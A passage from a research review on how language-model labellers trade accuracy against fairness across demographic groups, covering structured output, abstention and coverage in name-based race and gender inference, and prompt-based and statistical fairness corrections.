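A summary can also supplement the original data instead of replacing it. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied 471 clients of a homelessness charity. Llama models predicted which of four levels of housing each person would reach from recorded facts such as age, race, gender and earlier housing. In some versions, the models also received a language model's summary of outreach workers' notes.

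The fairness measure here is the opportunity gap, the difference between how often the model correctly identifies a given outcome for one group and how often it does so overall. The table shows the average gap across groups and outcomes:

| Model | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy with summaries | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, no extra training | 33.1% | 47.0% | 0.028 | 0.044 |
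| Llama 70B, no extra training | 23.2% | 30.8% | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Llama 70B, trained on this task | 70.2% | 68.6% | 0.071 | 0.021 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that training combined with summaries can improve both accuracy and fairness. The combination did improve both compared with a random forest, a conventional statistical model that reached 61.2% accuracy with an average gap of 0.071. But adding summaries to the trained Llama model improved fairness and slightly reduced accuracy. For the untrained models, summaries raised accuracy and widened the average gap.

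The test set contained only about 71 people (15% of the clients), so the drop from 70.2% to 68.6% amounts to roughly one person. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so the test set probably included only about 14 women, divided among four outcomes. Changing a few predictions could have changed the gaps considerably.

These results provide little evidence about word lists in any case, because the model received the full record along with the summary. The summary could add new information, but the model could still read everything in the record, including race and gender.

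### When a list costs accuracy

The information in a text about the true level of an attribute divides into two parts:

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;X \mid W)$$

The last term is the relevant information the text could still provide beyond the list. If it is zero, the list contains everything relevant, and a good enough second model can match the best possible direct labeller. If it is large, the list is incomplete, and *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that letting some of the remaining information bypass the concepts can keep accuracy high. For a social-attribute labeller, however, this could also reintroduce information about the group.

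Using concepts to sort text into broad categories seems to lose little accuracy. When Ranjbar and colleagues sorted news articles into four topics, an ordinary text classifier was 94.8% accurate, and the models that used concepts scored between 94.4% and 95.1%. On a dataset with many finely distinguished emotions, their main concept model did worse than the ordinary classifier, especially on rare emotions. A few concepts can easily separate sport from business, but they may not capture a subtle emotion that has few training examples.

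How well adjectives work as evidence also depends on the task. Using adjectives, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' model recognised offensive posts about as well as the best conventional classifier, with a macro-F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.79. It was much worse at sorting counter speech into types such as facts, humour and questions, at 0.63 compared with 0.75. Adjectives describe tone well, but they only indirectly show that a reply asks a question. In a small user study, 15 people rated 45% of the adjectives behind the "question" labels as irrelevant, compared with 12% for "denouncing".

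The same team also combined the adjectives with a conventional classifier that read the full text, which gives a rough test of whether a list is complete. Macro-F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for the types of counter speech and from 0.74 to 0.76 on a dataset of YouTube comments. It fell slightly on the other three datasets, so adding the text did not help there. Someone using word lists for intellect, appearance and power could run this check on each attribute separately. If the prompt asks only about personality, the full text would probably help most with appearance.

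## Structured outputs, fixed label sets and the option not to answer

A labeller has to end with an answer that a program can read, whether it answers directly, reasons first or passes a word list to a second model. *Show, Don't Tell* names structured output as one source of its tradeoff but does not test format alone. Structured output covers asking for a format, forcing the model to follow it, and limiting which labels the model can give, and these three choices can have different effects.

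### Asking, forcing and limiting the labels

An instruction such as "reply in JSON with the fields reasoning and label" doesn't guarantee that a model will use that format. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, gave 37 models such instructions. Most models above the smallest sizes included the requested JSON somewhere in their replies, but only a few consistently returned it with no surrounding text. The check used just 15 test items and models that developers have since replaced, so failure rates today are probably different.

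Constrained decoding forces the format. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give a rule for this that amounts to

$$q(v) = \frac{c(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{u} c(u)\,p(u)}$$

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v after everything it has written so far, and q(v) is the probability once the software has masked the invalid tokens. The factor c(v) is 1 if the grammar, the set of rules that defines the format, allows v as the next token, and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all possible tokens, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

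A JSON grammar guarantees that brackets and quotation marks are in the right places, but the label field can still contain any words. A fixed label set also restricts that field to listed values, for example "low", "neutral" or "high".

An invented example shows how a closed set can widen a gap between groups. A story gives little evidence about a treasurer's power. A model that can write anything answers "unclear" 80% of the time, whether the treasurer is a woman or a man. The rest of the time it leans on a stereotype:

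| | "Unclear" | "High" | "Low" | "High" if only "high" and "low" are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| Woman | 80% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The gap in "high" labels grows from 10 points to 50. In general, if the model puts a share m of its probability on the permitted labels for both versions, masking everything else divides the gap by m (here 0.2). If the software always picks the most probable token, the free model answers "unclear" for both treasurers, while the constrained one labels the man "high" and the woman "low". A prompt that lists the permitted labels would also change the model's probabilities, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

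Constrained decoding can also distort the choice between permitted labels, because it checks only one token at a time. Suppose the labels are "high" and "not high", and an unconstrained model would write "not clear" with a probability of 60%, "high" with 30% and "not high" with 10%. Because "not" is a valid first word, the constrained model starts with it 70% of the time, and then the only valid next word is "high". It therefore returns "not high" more often than "high", although "high" was three times as likely without the constraint. Labels that don't share a first word with other likely answers avoid this.

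### What a format costs in accuracy

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it must use a set format. They tested six open-weight models and four closed ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

For the open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss came from the request for a format, although most earlier attempts to reduce the loss had tried to improve constrained decoding. On the three reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

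The newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. These are averages over the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, free answer | Change when asked for a format | Change when also forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
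| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

GPT-5.4 nano did about as well with JSON as with free text, and its large loss came from other formats. When forced to use XML for mathematics, it often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem instead of a solution, and its accuracy fell by 59 points.

Among the open models, the tax was largest where the format changed the length of the answer most. Structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens, which suggests that the models were cutting their visible reasoning short. Letting them reason first recovered most of the loss. In the two-pass method, the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Built-in thinking improved 43 and worsened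 11. (In a labeller, the second pass would only copy a finished label into JSON. It would not have to judge the character, as the second model in a word-list labeller does.)

When asked to answer in a set format, the open models missed about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Average accuracy fell by only about four points, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. But a labeller could likewise be about as accurate in both formats while mislabelling different people, and the published averages would not show whether one group had more of the new errors.

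Labelling a character usually requires less reasoning than solving a competition problem, and Lee and colleagues note that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on both reasoning and classification. The classification tasks included choosing among 49 diagnoses, sorting financial texts and identifying types of stereotype. Forcing the models to answer in JSON reduced accuracy on the reasoning tasks, but on classification JSON was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

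Tam and colleagues suggest that forced JSON helped by narrowing the possible answers. That explanation is doubtful for the commercial models, because their JSON mode guaranteed only valid JSON, which can contain any label. The format may instead have reduced rambling answers that were hard to interpret. A direct test would keep the JSON format the same and compare a label field that accepts any text with one limited to a fixed set of labels.

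Their results also show that an output format can override a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. On one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's forced JSON always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model in effect answered directly. In a later test with GPT-4o mini, a strict schema, which fixes the fields as well as the syntax, scored 5 to 10 points higher than the looser JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks.

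The format also affected how many answers a program could read. On the stereotype task, 10.3% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies had parsing errors, compared with 0.1% of its replies in YAML, another plain-text notation. Llama 3 8B's error rates were 1.6% in JSON and 22.0% in XML. An analyst who discards unreadable replies therefore tests each format on a slightly different set of texts.

### Whether the format affects groups differently

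There is much less evidence on fairness. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) compared JSON with free text, but it measured the influence of emotional stories rather than demographic groups. Eight models decided loan applications, grade appeals and medical priority under explicit rules. Some cases included an emotional hardship story that was irrelevant under the rules, and others included a neutral passage of similar length. Replacing JSON with free text changed the effect of the hardship story on approval rates by only −0.2 percentage points.

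We can learn little from this result about labelling social attributes. With free text, the 95% interval for the effect of the hardship story ran from −4.2 to +2.8 points, so a moderate difference between formats could have gone unnoticed. The cases also had clear answers. An applicant with a credit score of 672 fails a threshold of 680 however the model presents its decision. The format could affect the answer much more when a story only hints at a character's power.

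Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested eight ways of telling diffusion language models how to format their answers. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. The questions came from a version of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Depending on the wording of the instruction, between 3.8% and 11.4% of answers did not follow the format. The researchers compared the wordings only on this failure rate, so the test does not show whether any wording was fairer.

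The rest of the study gives reason to suspect that such technical choices matter. Changing settings such as how many blanks the model fills at each step shifted the bias scores by more than 40% for all three models, and often changed which model looked least biased. The scores covered only answers in the correct format, and at the fastest settings one model broke the format so often that its scores became unreliable.

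*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) is the only study here that links a format to gaps between demographic groups. It varied the input format, giving automated credit workflows the same records in different file formats. In one dataset, three workflows treated combinations of age and job differently when the records were in CSV, a simple table format, but identically in other formats. A Google workflow reached opposite decisions about the same 50-year-old man depending on the format. It rejected him when his record was in JSON, and the evidence it gave shifted towards his age, sex and marriage. These are the most extreme cases in the study, so they show that a format can create a gap but not how often this happens.

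None of these studies compared accuracy by group while changing only the output format and keeping the text and labels the same, so the claim that structured output contributes to the fairness-accuracy tradeoff remains untested.

### Neutral, unknown and refused

A fixed label set can include an option not to answer, but researchers score that option in different ways. In the portrayal experiment, "neutral" meant that the text gave too little evidence, and it was scored like any other label, as correct for some characters and wrong for others. On ambiguous BBQ questions, "cannot be determined" is always correct. Pipal and colleagues, in their study of names, count "Unknown" as no label.

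The same caution in a model can therefore count as an error, a correct answer or a gap in coverage. When adding an identity to a story moved labels from "low" to "neutral", accuracy fell because the answer key still had "low" as the correct label. If the experimenters had treated "neutral" as a missing answer, accuracy on the remaining labels might have looked better, but coverage would have fallen.

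Declining to answer is often sensible. Suppose a wrong label does one unit of harm, a missing label does d units, and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering does less expected harm than declining when 1 − p < d. If a wrong label is four times as harmful as a missing one, d is 0.25, and the model should answer only when p is above 0.75.

Letting a model decline to label unclear names can leave one group with far fewer labels, even if the same rule applies to everyone. In an invented collection of names, a model choosing between two labels is right 95% of the time on clear names and 50% of the time on unclear ones. Clear names make up 80% of group A but 40% of group B, so a model that labels only clear names labels twice as large a share of group A.

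| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Per-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, labelling every name | 86% | 68% | 18 points | 81 |
| Accuracy, labelling only clear names | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0 |
| Coverage, labelling only clear names | 80% | 40% | 40 points | – |
| Correct labels as a share of all names | 76% | 38% | 38 points | 361 |

The cautious labeller gives group B correct labels half as often as group A. However, when only the names it labels are scored, it is more accurate than the other labeller and perfectly fair, so it would Pareto-dominate the other labeller on accuracy and fairness. Analysts therefore need to compare coverage as well. Two labellers are comparable on accuracy and fairness only if they answer for similar shares of each group, or if the analyst counts missing labels explicitly.

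### Claude Haiku and the other half of the voters

Pipal and colleagues found this problem in real data. They gave the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters to three language models and to older tools that infer race from names. They then compared the labels with self-reported race for the 17,998 voters who identified as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the voters it labelled, 89.3%, but it labelled only 50.5% of the voters. An older neural network called pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time.

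On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0%, slightly better than Haiku. When Pipal and colleagues matched Haiku's coverage by keeping only pyethnicity's most confident labels, pyethnicity scored 94.1%. Haiku had appeared to lead because it skipped harder names. Pyethnicity was right about only 66.6% of the voters that Haiku left out.

This test at matched coverage shows how much accuracy a labeller could gain by not answering, much as the random-replacement baseline shows how much fairness it could gain by guessing. The two sets of voters still differ, since Pyethnicity's most confident half included 29.4% of the Black voters, while Haiku labelled 25.0% of them.

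Coverage differed greatly between groups:

| Group | Haiku's coverage | Haiku's accuracy when it gave a label | Haiku's correct labels, share of all | pyethnicity's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% | 87.7% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 64.1% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% | 76.5% |
| Per-group variance | – | 124 | 586 | 84 |

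Haiku's accuracy differed more between groups than pyethnicity's did, even when missing labels were left out, and counting them made the differences much larger. Counting missing labels also changes which groups appear badly served. Among the voters Haiku labelled, White voters had almost the highest accuracy, but among all voters they were less than half as likely as Hispanic voters to get a correct label.

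Uneven coverage also inflated Haiku's overall accuracy. The average of 89.3% gives most weight to the groups Haiku labelled most often, including Hispanic voters, whom it recognised best. Weighting each group by its number of voters would lower the figure to 85.8%.

About 2,000 voters had reported being American Indian, multiracial or of "Other" race. None of the four categories in the scoring scheme was correct for them, so the best option was not to answer. Haiku gave no usable label for 65% of them, while the simplest surname tool labelled nearly all of them, usually as White. Measuring accuracy only on people who fit the categories leaves out these errors.

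### Why the labels were missing

About 29% of Haiku's answers were "Unknown", which the prompt allowed, and 21% were refusals. Another 1% named a category outside the scoring scheme, mainly Middle Eastern. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never refused, but it answered "Unknown" for 9% of voters.

Uncertainty alone does not seem to explain Haiku's missing labels, because more information did not always increase its coverage. In a smaller test by Pipal and colleagues, Haiku labelled 9.9% of voters from first names, 28.8% from surnames and 53.8% from full names, but coverage fell to 31.1% when they added the voter's county. The county was useful evidence, since it made Gemini slightly more accurate. Pipal and colleagues suggest that a name with a place looks more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may lead the model to refuse, but the test does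 not establish the cause.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Asking for a person's "ethnic or cultural background" and renaming the categories reduced Haiku's coverage to 1%. Every prompt that raised coverage lowered accuracy on the names the model labelled. This pattern was clearest when the models inferred gender from 200 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. A label counts as "correct" if it matches the gender of most people with that name, and each total is coverage multiplied by accuracy.

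| Prompt | Haiku: coverage | Haiku: accuracy | Haiku: total correct | Gemini: coverage | Gemini: accuracy | Gemini: total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 8% | 94% | 8% | 26% | 94% | 24% |
| Described as research on Chinese scholarly publishing | 67% | 75% | 50% | 62% | 86% | 53% |
| Asks which gender the name is more often associated with | 100% | 55% | 55% | 81% | 81% | 66% |
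| Five labelled examples | 49% | 77% | 38% | 43% | 92% | 40% |

With the plain instruction, Haiku labelled only about 16 names, so its 94% accuracy is a very imprecise estimate. The differences in coverage are too large to be due to chance, so "Unknown" did not always mean that the model had no information to base a label on. If Haiku still got the original 16 names mostly right when the prompt mentioned research, it got roughly 72% of the additional names it labelled right.

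A prompt can change which labels a model gives as well as how often it gives one. With the research prompt, Haiku labelled two thirds of the names and got half of all the names right. If it had kept those labels and flipped a coin for the rest, it would have got about 67% right. With the prompt about which gender is more common, it labelled every name but got only 55% right.

For race, the extra labels were much worse. Describing the task as research raised the share of 200 voters that Haiku labeled from 50% to 82%, but only about 31% of the added labels were correct, not much better than guessing among four groups.

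Pipal and colleagues used the plain instruction in their main tests. It gave the highest accuracy on labelled names but low coverage, so the prompt as well as the model explains why Haiku labelled only 8.2% of the 10,000 names in the full Chinese sample. Haiku correctly labelled only 10.4% of the mostly female names, compared with 61.6% for Genderize.io, an older tool based on name frequencies. But when Haiku did label a name female, it was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Genderize.io. Someone looking for a few reliable examples might prefer Haiku, but someone estimating the share of women in a field could not treat the names it labelled as representative.

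### How missing labels distort an estimate

Many researchers use labels to compare groups, and missing labels can bias that comparison even when the remaining labels are correct. Pipal and colleagues linked the North Carolina voters to their ages and party registrations. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. When calculated from Haiku's labels, the gap was 10.3 years, an overestimate of 6.0 years.

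Because the voters' own reports of race were available, the team could separate the error into two parts:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = (\hat\Delta - \Delta_S) + (\Delta_S - \Delta)$$

Here Δ, the true gap among all voters, is about 4.3 years. Δ_S, the true gap among the voters Haiku labelled, is about 8.7 years. The estimate with a hat, which uses Haiku's labels, is about 10.3 years. Missing labels added 4.4 years to the estimate, and wrong labels added 1.6.

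Nearly all of the 4.4 years came from "Unknown" answers. The Black voters who got this answer from Haiku were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made Black voters look younger than they are. Pipal and colleagues say this would fit with distinctive first names being more common among younger people, but they could not test this. Haiku's refusals had the opposite effect, because the Black voters it refused to label were younger than average. Reweighting the labelled voters by race cannot correct these biases, because they arise within each racial group.

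Filling the gaps with another tool can help one estimate and harm another. The table compares several methods on the age gap and on party registration, where Black voters were 52.9 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats:

| Method | Error in the age gap | Error in the registration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's labels | 6.0 years too large | 19.1 points too small |
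| pyethnicity's labels | 0.5 years too small | 25.7 points too small |
| Haiku's labels, with pyethnicity filling the gaps | 0.1 years too small | 26.2 points too small |
| pyethnicity's probabilities used as weights | 1.0 years too small | 32.3 points too small |
| BIRDiE, using surname and county | 0.6 years too large | 1.2 points too large |

The combined labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but they did worse than Haiku alone on registration. Using the second tool to label the people Haiku left unlabeled brings them back into the analysis, but it also adds that tool's mistakes. Those mistakes put some White voters in the Black group and vice versa, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

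Weighting voters by their probability of belonging to each race, instead of giving each voter one label, made the registration gap even smaller. A voter with a 50% probability of being Black counts half towards the average for Black voters and half towards the averages for other groups, which also makes the groups look more alike. BIRDiE, a statistical method, avoids most of this shrinkage by estimating race and party together, using a person's party to help estimate their race. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome (here, party). Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States.

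Whether a model gives a label can be evidence of a person's race. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Pipal and colleagues used this by treating "Unknown" and refusal as two more possible answers and combining Haiku's answers with probabilities based on surname and address. This made individual labels more accurate, even though Haiku gave no label half the time. It did not demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates, partly because Haiku also used the surname, and counting that evidence twice made the combined probabilities overconfident.

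The same selection problem could arise in a study of fiction. If a labeller returned "neutral" more often for powerless women than for powerless men, and a researcher dropped the neutral characters before comparing the two groups, the women would look more powerful than they are in the full set of stories.

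## Prompts and corrections designed to improve the tradeoff

If a labeller's errors fall unevenly across groups, an analyst can try to correct the labeller instead of replacing it. Researchers have tested corrections ranging from one extra sentence in the prompt to a small statistical model fitted to the answers. Some spread errors more evenly but lower accuracy, which moves the labeller along the Pareto frontier. Others improve either evenness or accuracy without harming the other. Most of the tests involve predictions about people, such as who earns over $50,000, and in many the goal is a kind of fairness other than equal accuracy.

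### Searching for a fairness instruction

In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2025), Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tested four corrections on two datasets about income, one about credit and one about public health insurance. A language model read each person's record and chose one of two labels. The main fairness measure was the parity ratio, which compares the shares of women and men who get the positive label by dividing the smaller share by the larger. If a model labels 23% of women and 35% of men as high earners, the ratio is 0.66. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal.

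The researchers first wrote instructions by hand, such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions". These helped some models, but no single wording worked for all of them. The researchers then had each model write its own one-sentence instructions over 100 rounds. In each round, they gave the model three earlier instructions (the fairest so far and two random ones), along with the parity ratio and the shares of positive labels that each had produced, and the model wrote a new one.

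The team kept the instructions on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and parity, then reported the most accurate one with a parity ratio of at least 0.9. To make this choice, they estimated accuracy from only 50 labelled records, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points. They measured parity on the test records themselves, so the published ratios are probably somewhat better than the same instructions would achieve on new people.

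Some of the improvements were large. On the health insurance data, the chosen instruction raised both the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, from 62% to 67%, and its parity ratio, from 0.73 to 0.96. On the older income dataset, from the 1994 US census, Mistral 7B stayed well below the target ratio of 0.9. Its best instruction raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.55 and lowered accuracy from 83% to 81%.

An appendix to the 2024 preprint by Cherepanova and colleagues gives the wording of that instruction: "Predict based on features that are statistically independent of both income and gender." Following it literally would hurt accuracy, because features unrelated to income are little help in predicting it. Mistral's accuracy barely fell, so the model evidently didn't follow the instruction literally. The effects of other instructions were just as hard to predict. On the same data, two instructions that both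 asked Mixtral 8x7B for equal shares of women and men gave ratios of 0.99 and 0.55.

A few of the winning instructions set quotas. One told Llama to label women with certain kinds of job as good credit risks at a rate at least 10% higher than men with the same kinds of job. A similar instruction for labelling stories would result in more women being labelled "powerful" on the same evidence.

### When a warning about bias backfires

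In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested simpler wording that any user could add to a prompt. Three small open models recommended jobs or news to 300 users per dataset, based on ten items from each user's history. The neutral prompt referred to "this user", and other versions replaced those words with a pronoun such as "her" or a role such as "a senior citizen". The team then added one of three fairness prompts, which gave the model the role of an unbiased recommender, asked it to reflect on potential biases, or named gender or age as the bias to avoid.

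Rotar and colleagues measured how similar the recommendations for each pronoun or role were to the neutral ones, and treated differences between groups as unfairness. In the best case, the prompt to reflect on biases reduced the spread across age groups by 74% when Llama 3.1 8B recommended jobs. But all three prompts made Gemma 2 9B less fair by gender on the same task, widening the gap between the most and least similar groups from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

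The prompt that named gender also caused overcorrection. When it referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sports, while recommendations for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. The instruction seems to have drawn attention to gender instead of removing its influence. A similar instruction could introduce the opposite bias in labelling by leading a labeller to overrate women's power in stories.

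The fairness score can be misleading. For news, the spread across age groups was often close to zero because mentioning any age role changed almost all the recommendations. Every group's list was about equally different from the neutral one, so the models scored as fair even though they were highly sensitive to age.

One fairness prompt also made Llama's job recommendations less relevant, lowering their similarity to users' actual choices from 0.42 to 0.34. The paper's table lists this drop under the prompt that produced the 74% improvement, but it is reported in the text as a result of the unbiased-role prompt.

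### Examples, soft prompts and revised answers

The other three methods in Cherepanova and colleagues' study change something besides the instruction.

In the chosen-examples method, the prompt shows worked examples before each new record. These are the most similar records of people of the same sex, labelled with the model's own earlier answers. The researchers tested 36 combinations of the proportions of positive examples for women and for men. Showing more positive examples for women raised the share of women the model labelled positive, eventually above the share of men. Randomly chosen examples had little effect.

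A soft prompt replaces part of the written prompt with lists of numbers that training can adjust. Cherepanova and colleagues tuned the equivalent of 50 tokens on 1,000 records, using the model's own earlier answers as labels. They penalised both the difference between the sexes in the probability of a positive label and departures from the earlier answers. Tuning a soft prompt requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't provide for closed models.

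In self-refinement, the model labels 40 people at once and compares the share of women who get a positive label with the share of men who do. If the shares differ by more than 15 percentage points, the model changes some borderline answers. A person's label can therefore depend on who else is in the batch.

These results are from the older income dataset. The equalised odds ratio compares the two groups' error rates separately for people who earn over $50,000 and people who don't, and its ideal value is again 1.

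| Model and correction | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalised odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 77% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, optimised instruction | 77% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, chosen examples | 76% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, soft prompt | 73% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
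| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet, none | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-refinement | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Cherepanova and colleagues recommend chosen examples and optimised instructions as the best general options, and the table supports this. Soft prompts reduced accuracy more and used the most processor time, about 120 hours per model and dataset, compared with 60 for chosen examples and 35 for optimised instructions. Self-refinement needed little computing, but on the health insurance data it made parity worse for both models tested.

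Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. About 76% of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less. If the 1,000 test records have the same mix, a useless labeller that answered "no" for everyone would be about 76% accurate and would treat women and men identically. It would score better on these measures than both soft prompts and the self-refined version of Claude.

### Equal rates are not equal accuracy

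These methods try to give women and men positive labels equally often. A labeller of social attributes usually needs to be equally accurate for each group instead, though equal rates may be a reasonable goal for a lender or an employer. The two goals conflict when an attribute really is more common in one group.

Suppose a collection of novels has 100 female and 100 male characters, and 30 of the women and 60 of the men are truly portrayed as powerful. The table compares a perfect labeller with two that equalise the rates while making as few mistakes as possible:

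| Labeller | Labelled "high", women / men | Accuracy, women / men | Overall accuracy | Per-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Equal rates of 45% | 45% / 45% | 85% / 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Equal rates of 60% | 60% / 60% | 70% / 100% | 85% | 225 |

To reach 45% for both, the labeller has to call 15 weak women powerful and 15 powerful men weak. To reach 60%, it has to mislabel 30 women. In general, if a share p of a group truly has the attribute and the labeller gives the label to a share s, then

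$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - |s - p|$$

Equalising the rates need not cost any accuracy when the texts are matched, because the correct labels are then the same for both groups.

In the published results too, parity sometimes improved while equalised odds got worse. On the newer income dataset, chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 and left its accuracy at 76%, but lowered its equalised odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. Across all the models, methods and datasets in the study, parity improved in 37 of 40 results, and equalised odds got worse in 13 of those 37.

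Cherepanova and colleagues chose parity partly because an analyst can measure it without knowing the correct labels. They note that prompt optimisation could use another measure if labelled data were available. For a story labeller, the feedback in each round could be the accuracy for each group. Fifty labelled texts would be too few for this. With 25 texts per group and accuracy near 60%, each group's figure would have a standard error of about ten points, so the search would mostly select prompts that scored well by chance.

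### A small classifier fitted to a closed model's answers

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, leave the language model as it is and correct its output. Their method can target equal error rates as well as equal shares of positive labels. It relies on a mathematical result about the most accurate classifier that satisfies such a fairness requirement. To equalise error rates, that classifier needs only the probability of each combination of group and correct label, given the input. The method therefore tries to extract those probabilities from the model:

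1. The analyst writes multiple-choice questions about the label and the group. For income and race, one prompt asks whether a person earns over $50,000. Two more ask for the person's race, supposing first that the income is above that level and then that it isn't.
2. The analyst sends these prompts for every record and reads the probability the model gives to each answer letter. If the company doesn't reveal probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by asking repeatedly and counting the answers.
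3. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate for each combination of group and label:

$$p(a, j \mid x) = p(j \mid x)\,p(a \mid j, x)$$

 Here x is the input, a is a group and j is a possible correct label. The analyst adjusts these estimates using examples with known groups and labels.
4. A standard fairness algorithm learns a rule from the same examples. In one version, the rule gives each label k a score and picks the highest:

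$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \sum_{a,j} w_{k,a,j}\;p(a,j \mid x)$$

The algorithm sets the weights w to make the labels as accurate as possible while keeping the gap between groups within a chosen limit. Changing the limit produces a curve of labellers that differ in accuracy and fairness.

In effect, the rule can apply a different cut-off depending on the likely group. If a model tends to underrate women's power, the rule might label a character "high" at a probability of 45% when the text is probably about a woman and at 55% when it is probably about a man. This can correct a consistent bias, but it can also create counterfactual flips, because the same evidence may be enough for a "high" label in one version of a story and not in the other.

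Xian and colleagues tested the method with four models, including the closed model GPT-4o, on three sets of records and two sets of texts. For the texts, the models inferred which of 28 occupations a person had from a biography and judged whether online comments were toxic. The researchers scored each method by how much more accurate it was than giving everyone the most common label, with extra weight for results that had small gaps between groups. This avoids rewarding a constant answer like the one in the income example. The fairness algorithms generally achieved better tradeoffs than the uncorrected model.

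The method is most useful when labelled data are scarce. For the older income dataset, it condenses each record to four numbers, one for each combination of sex and income. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, algorithms trained on these four numbers outperformed the same algorithms trained on the original records or on the model's internal representation of them, which contains thousands of numbers. With more examples, the method stopped improving and the others overtook it. Like a word list, the four numbers leave out some of the evidence.

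Leaving out the questions about the group usually made the tradeoff worse. One exception was the biographies, where the model's probabilities for the 28 occupations were enough on their own to infer a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy.

This approach suits the labelling of social attributes better, but equal error rates don't guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose a labeller correctly labels 90% of powerful characters and 60% of the others, for women and men alike. In the collection of novels above, it would be right about 69% of the women and 78% of the men, because a larger share of the men are powerful. An analyst who wants equal accuracy would have to set that as the target. The analyst would also need texts with known groups and labels, and at least three queries per text.

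### Giving fairer reasoning more votes

Reasoning before answering can create or remove differences between groups, and the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, use this variation by having a model reason about the same case 32 times, then taking a vote that gives more weight to answers whose reasoning looks fair.

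A small language model, called a fairness reward model, scores the reasoning. It was trained on 255,000 steps of reasoning about questions from BBQ, the benchmark on social stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labeled each step as biased or unbiased. On a sample of 100 steps, its labels matched those of human annotators 75% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

The reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the average over the steps, r_k, is the score for attempt k. The weight of that attempt's vote is

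$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

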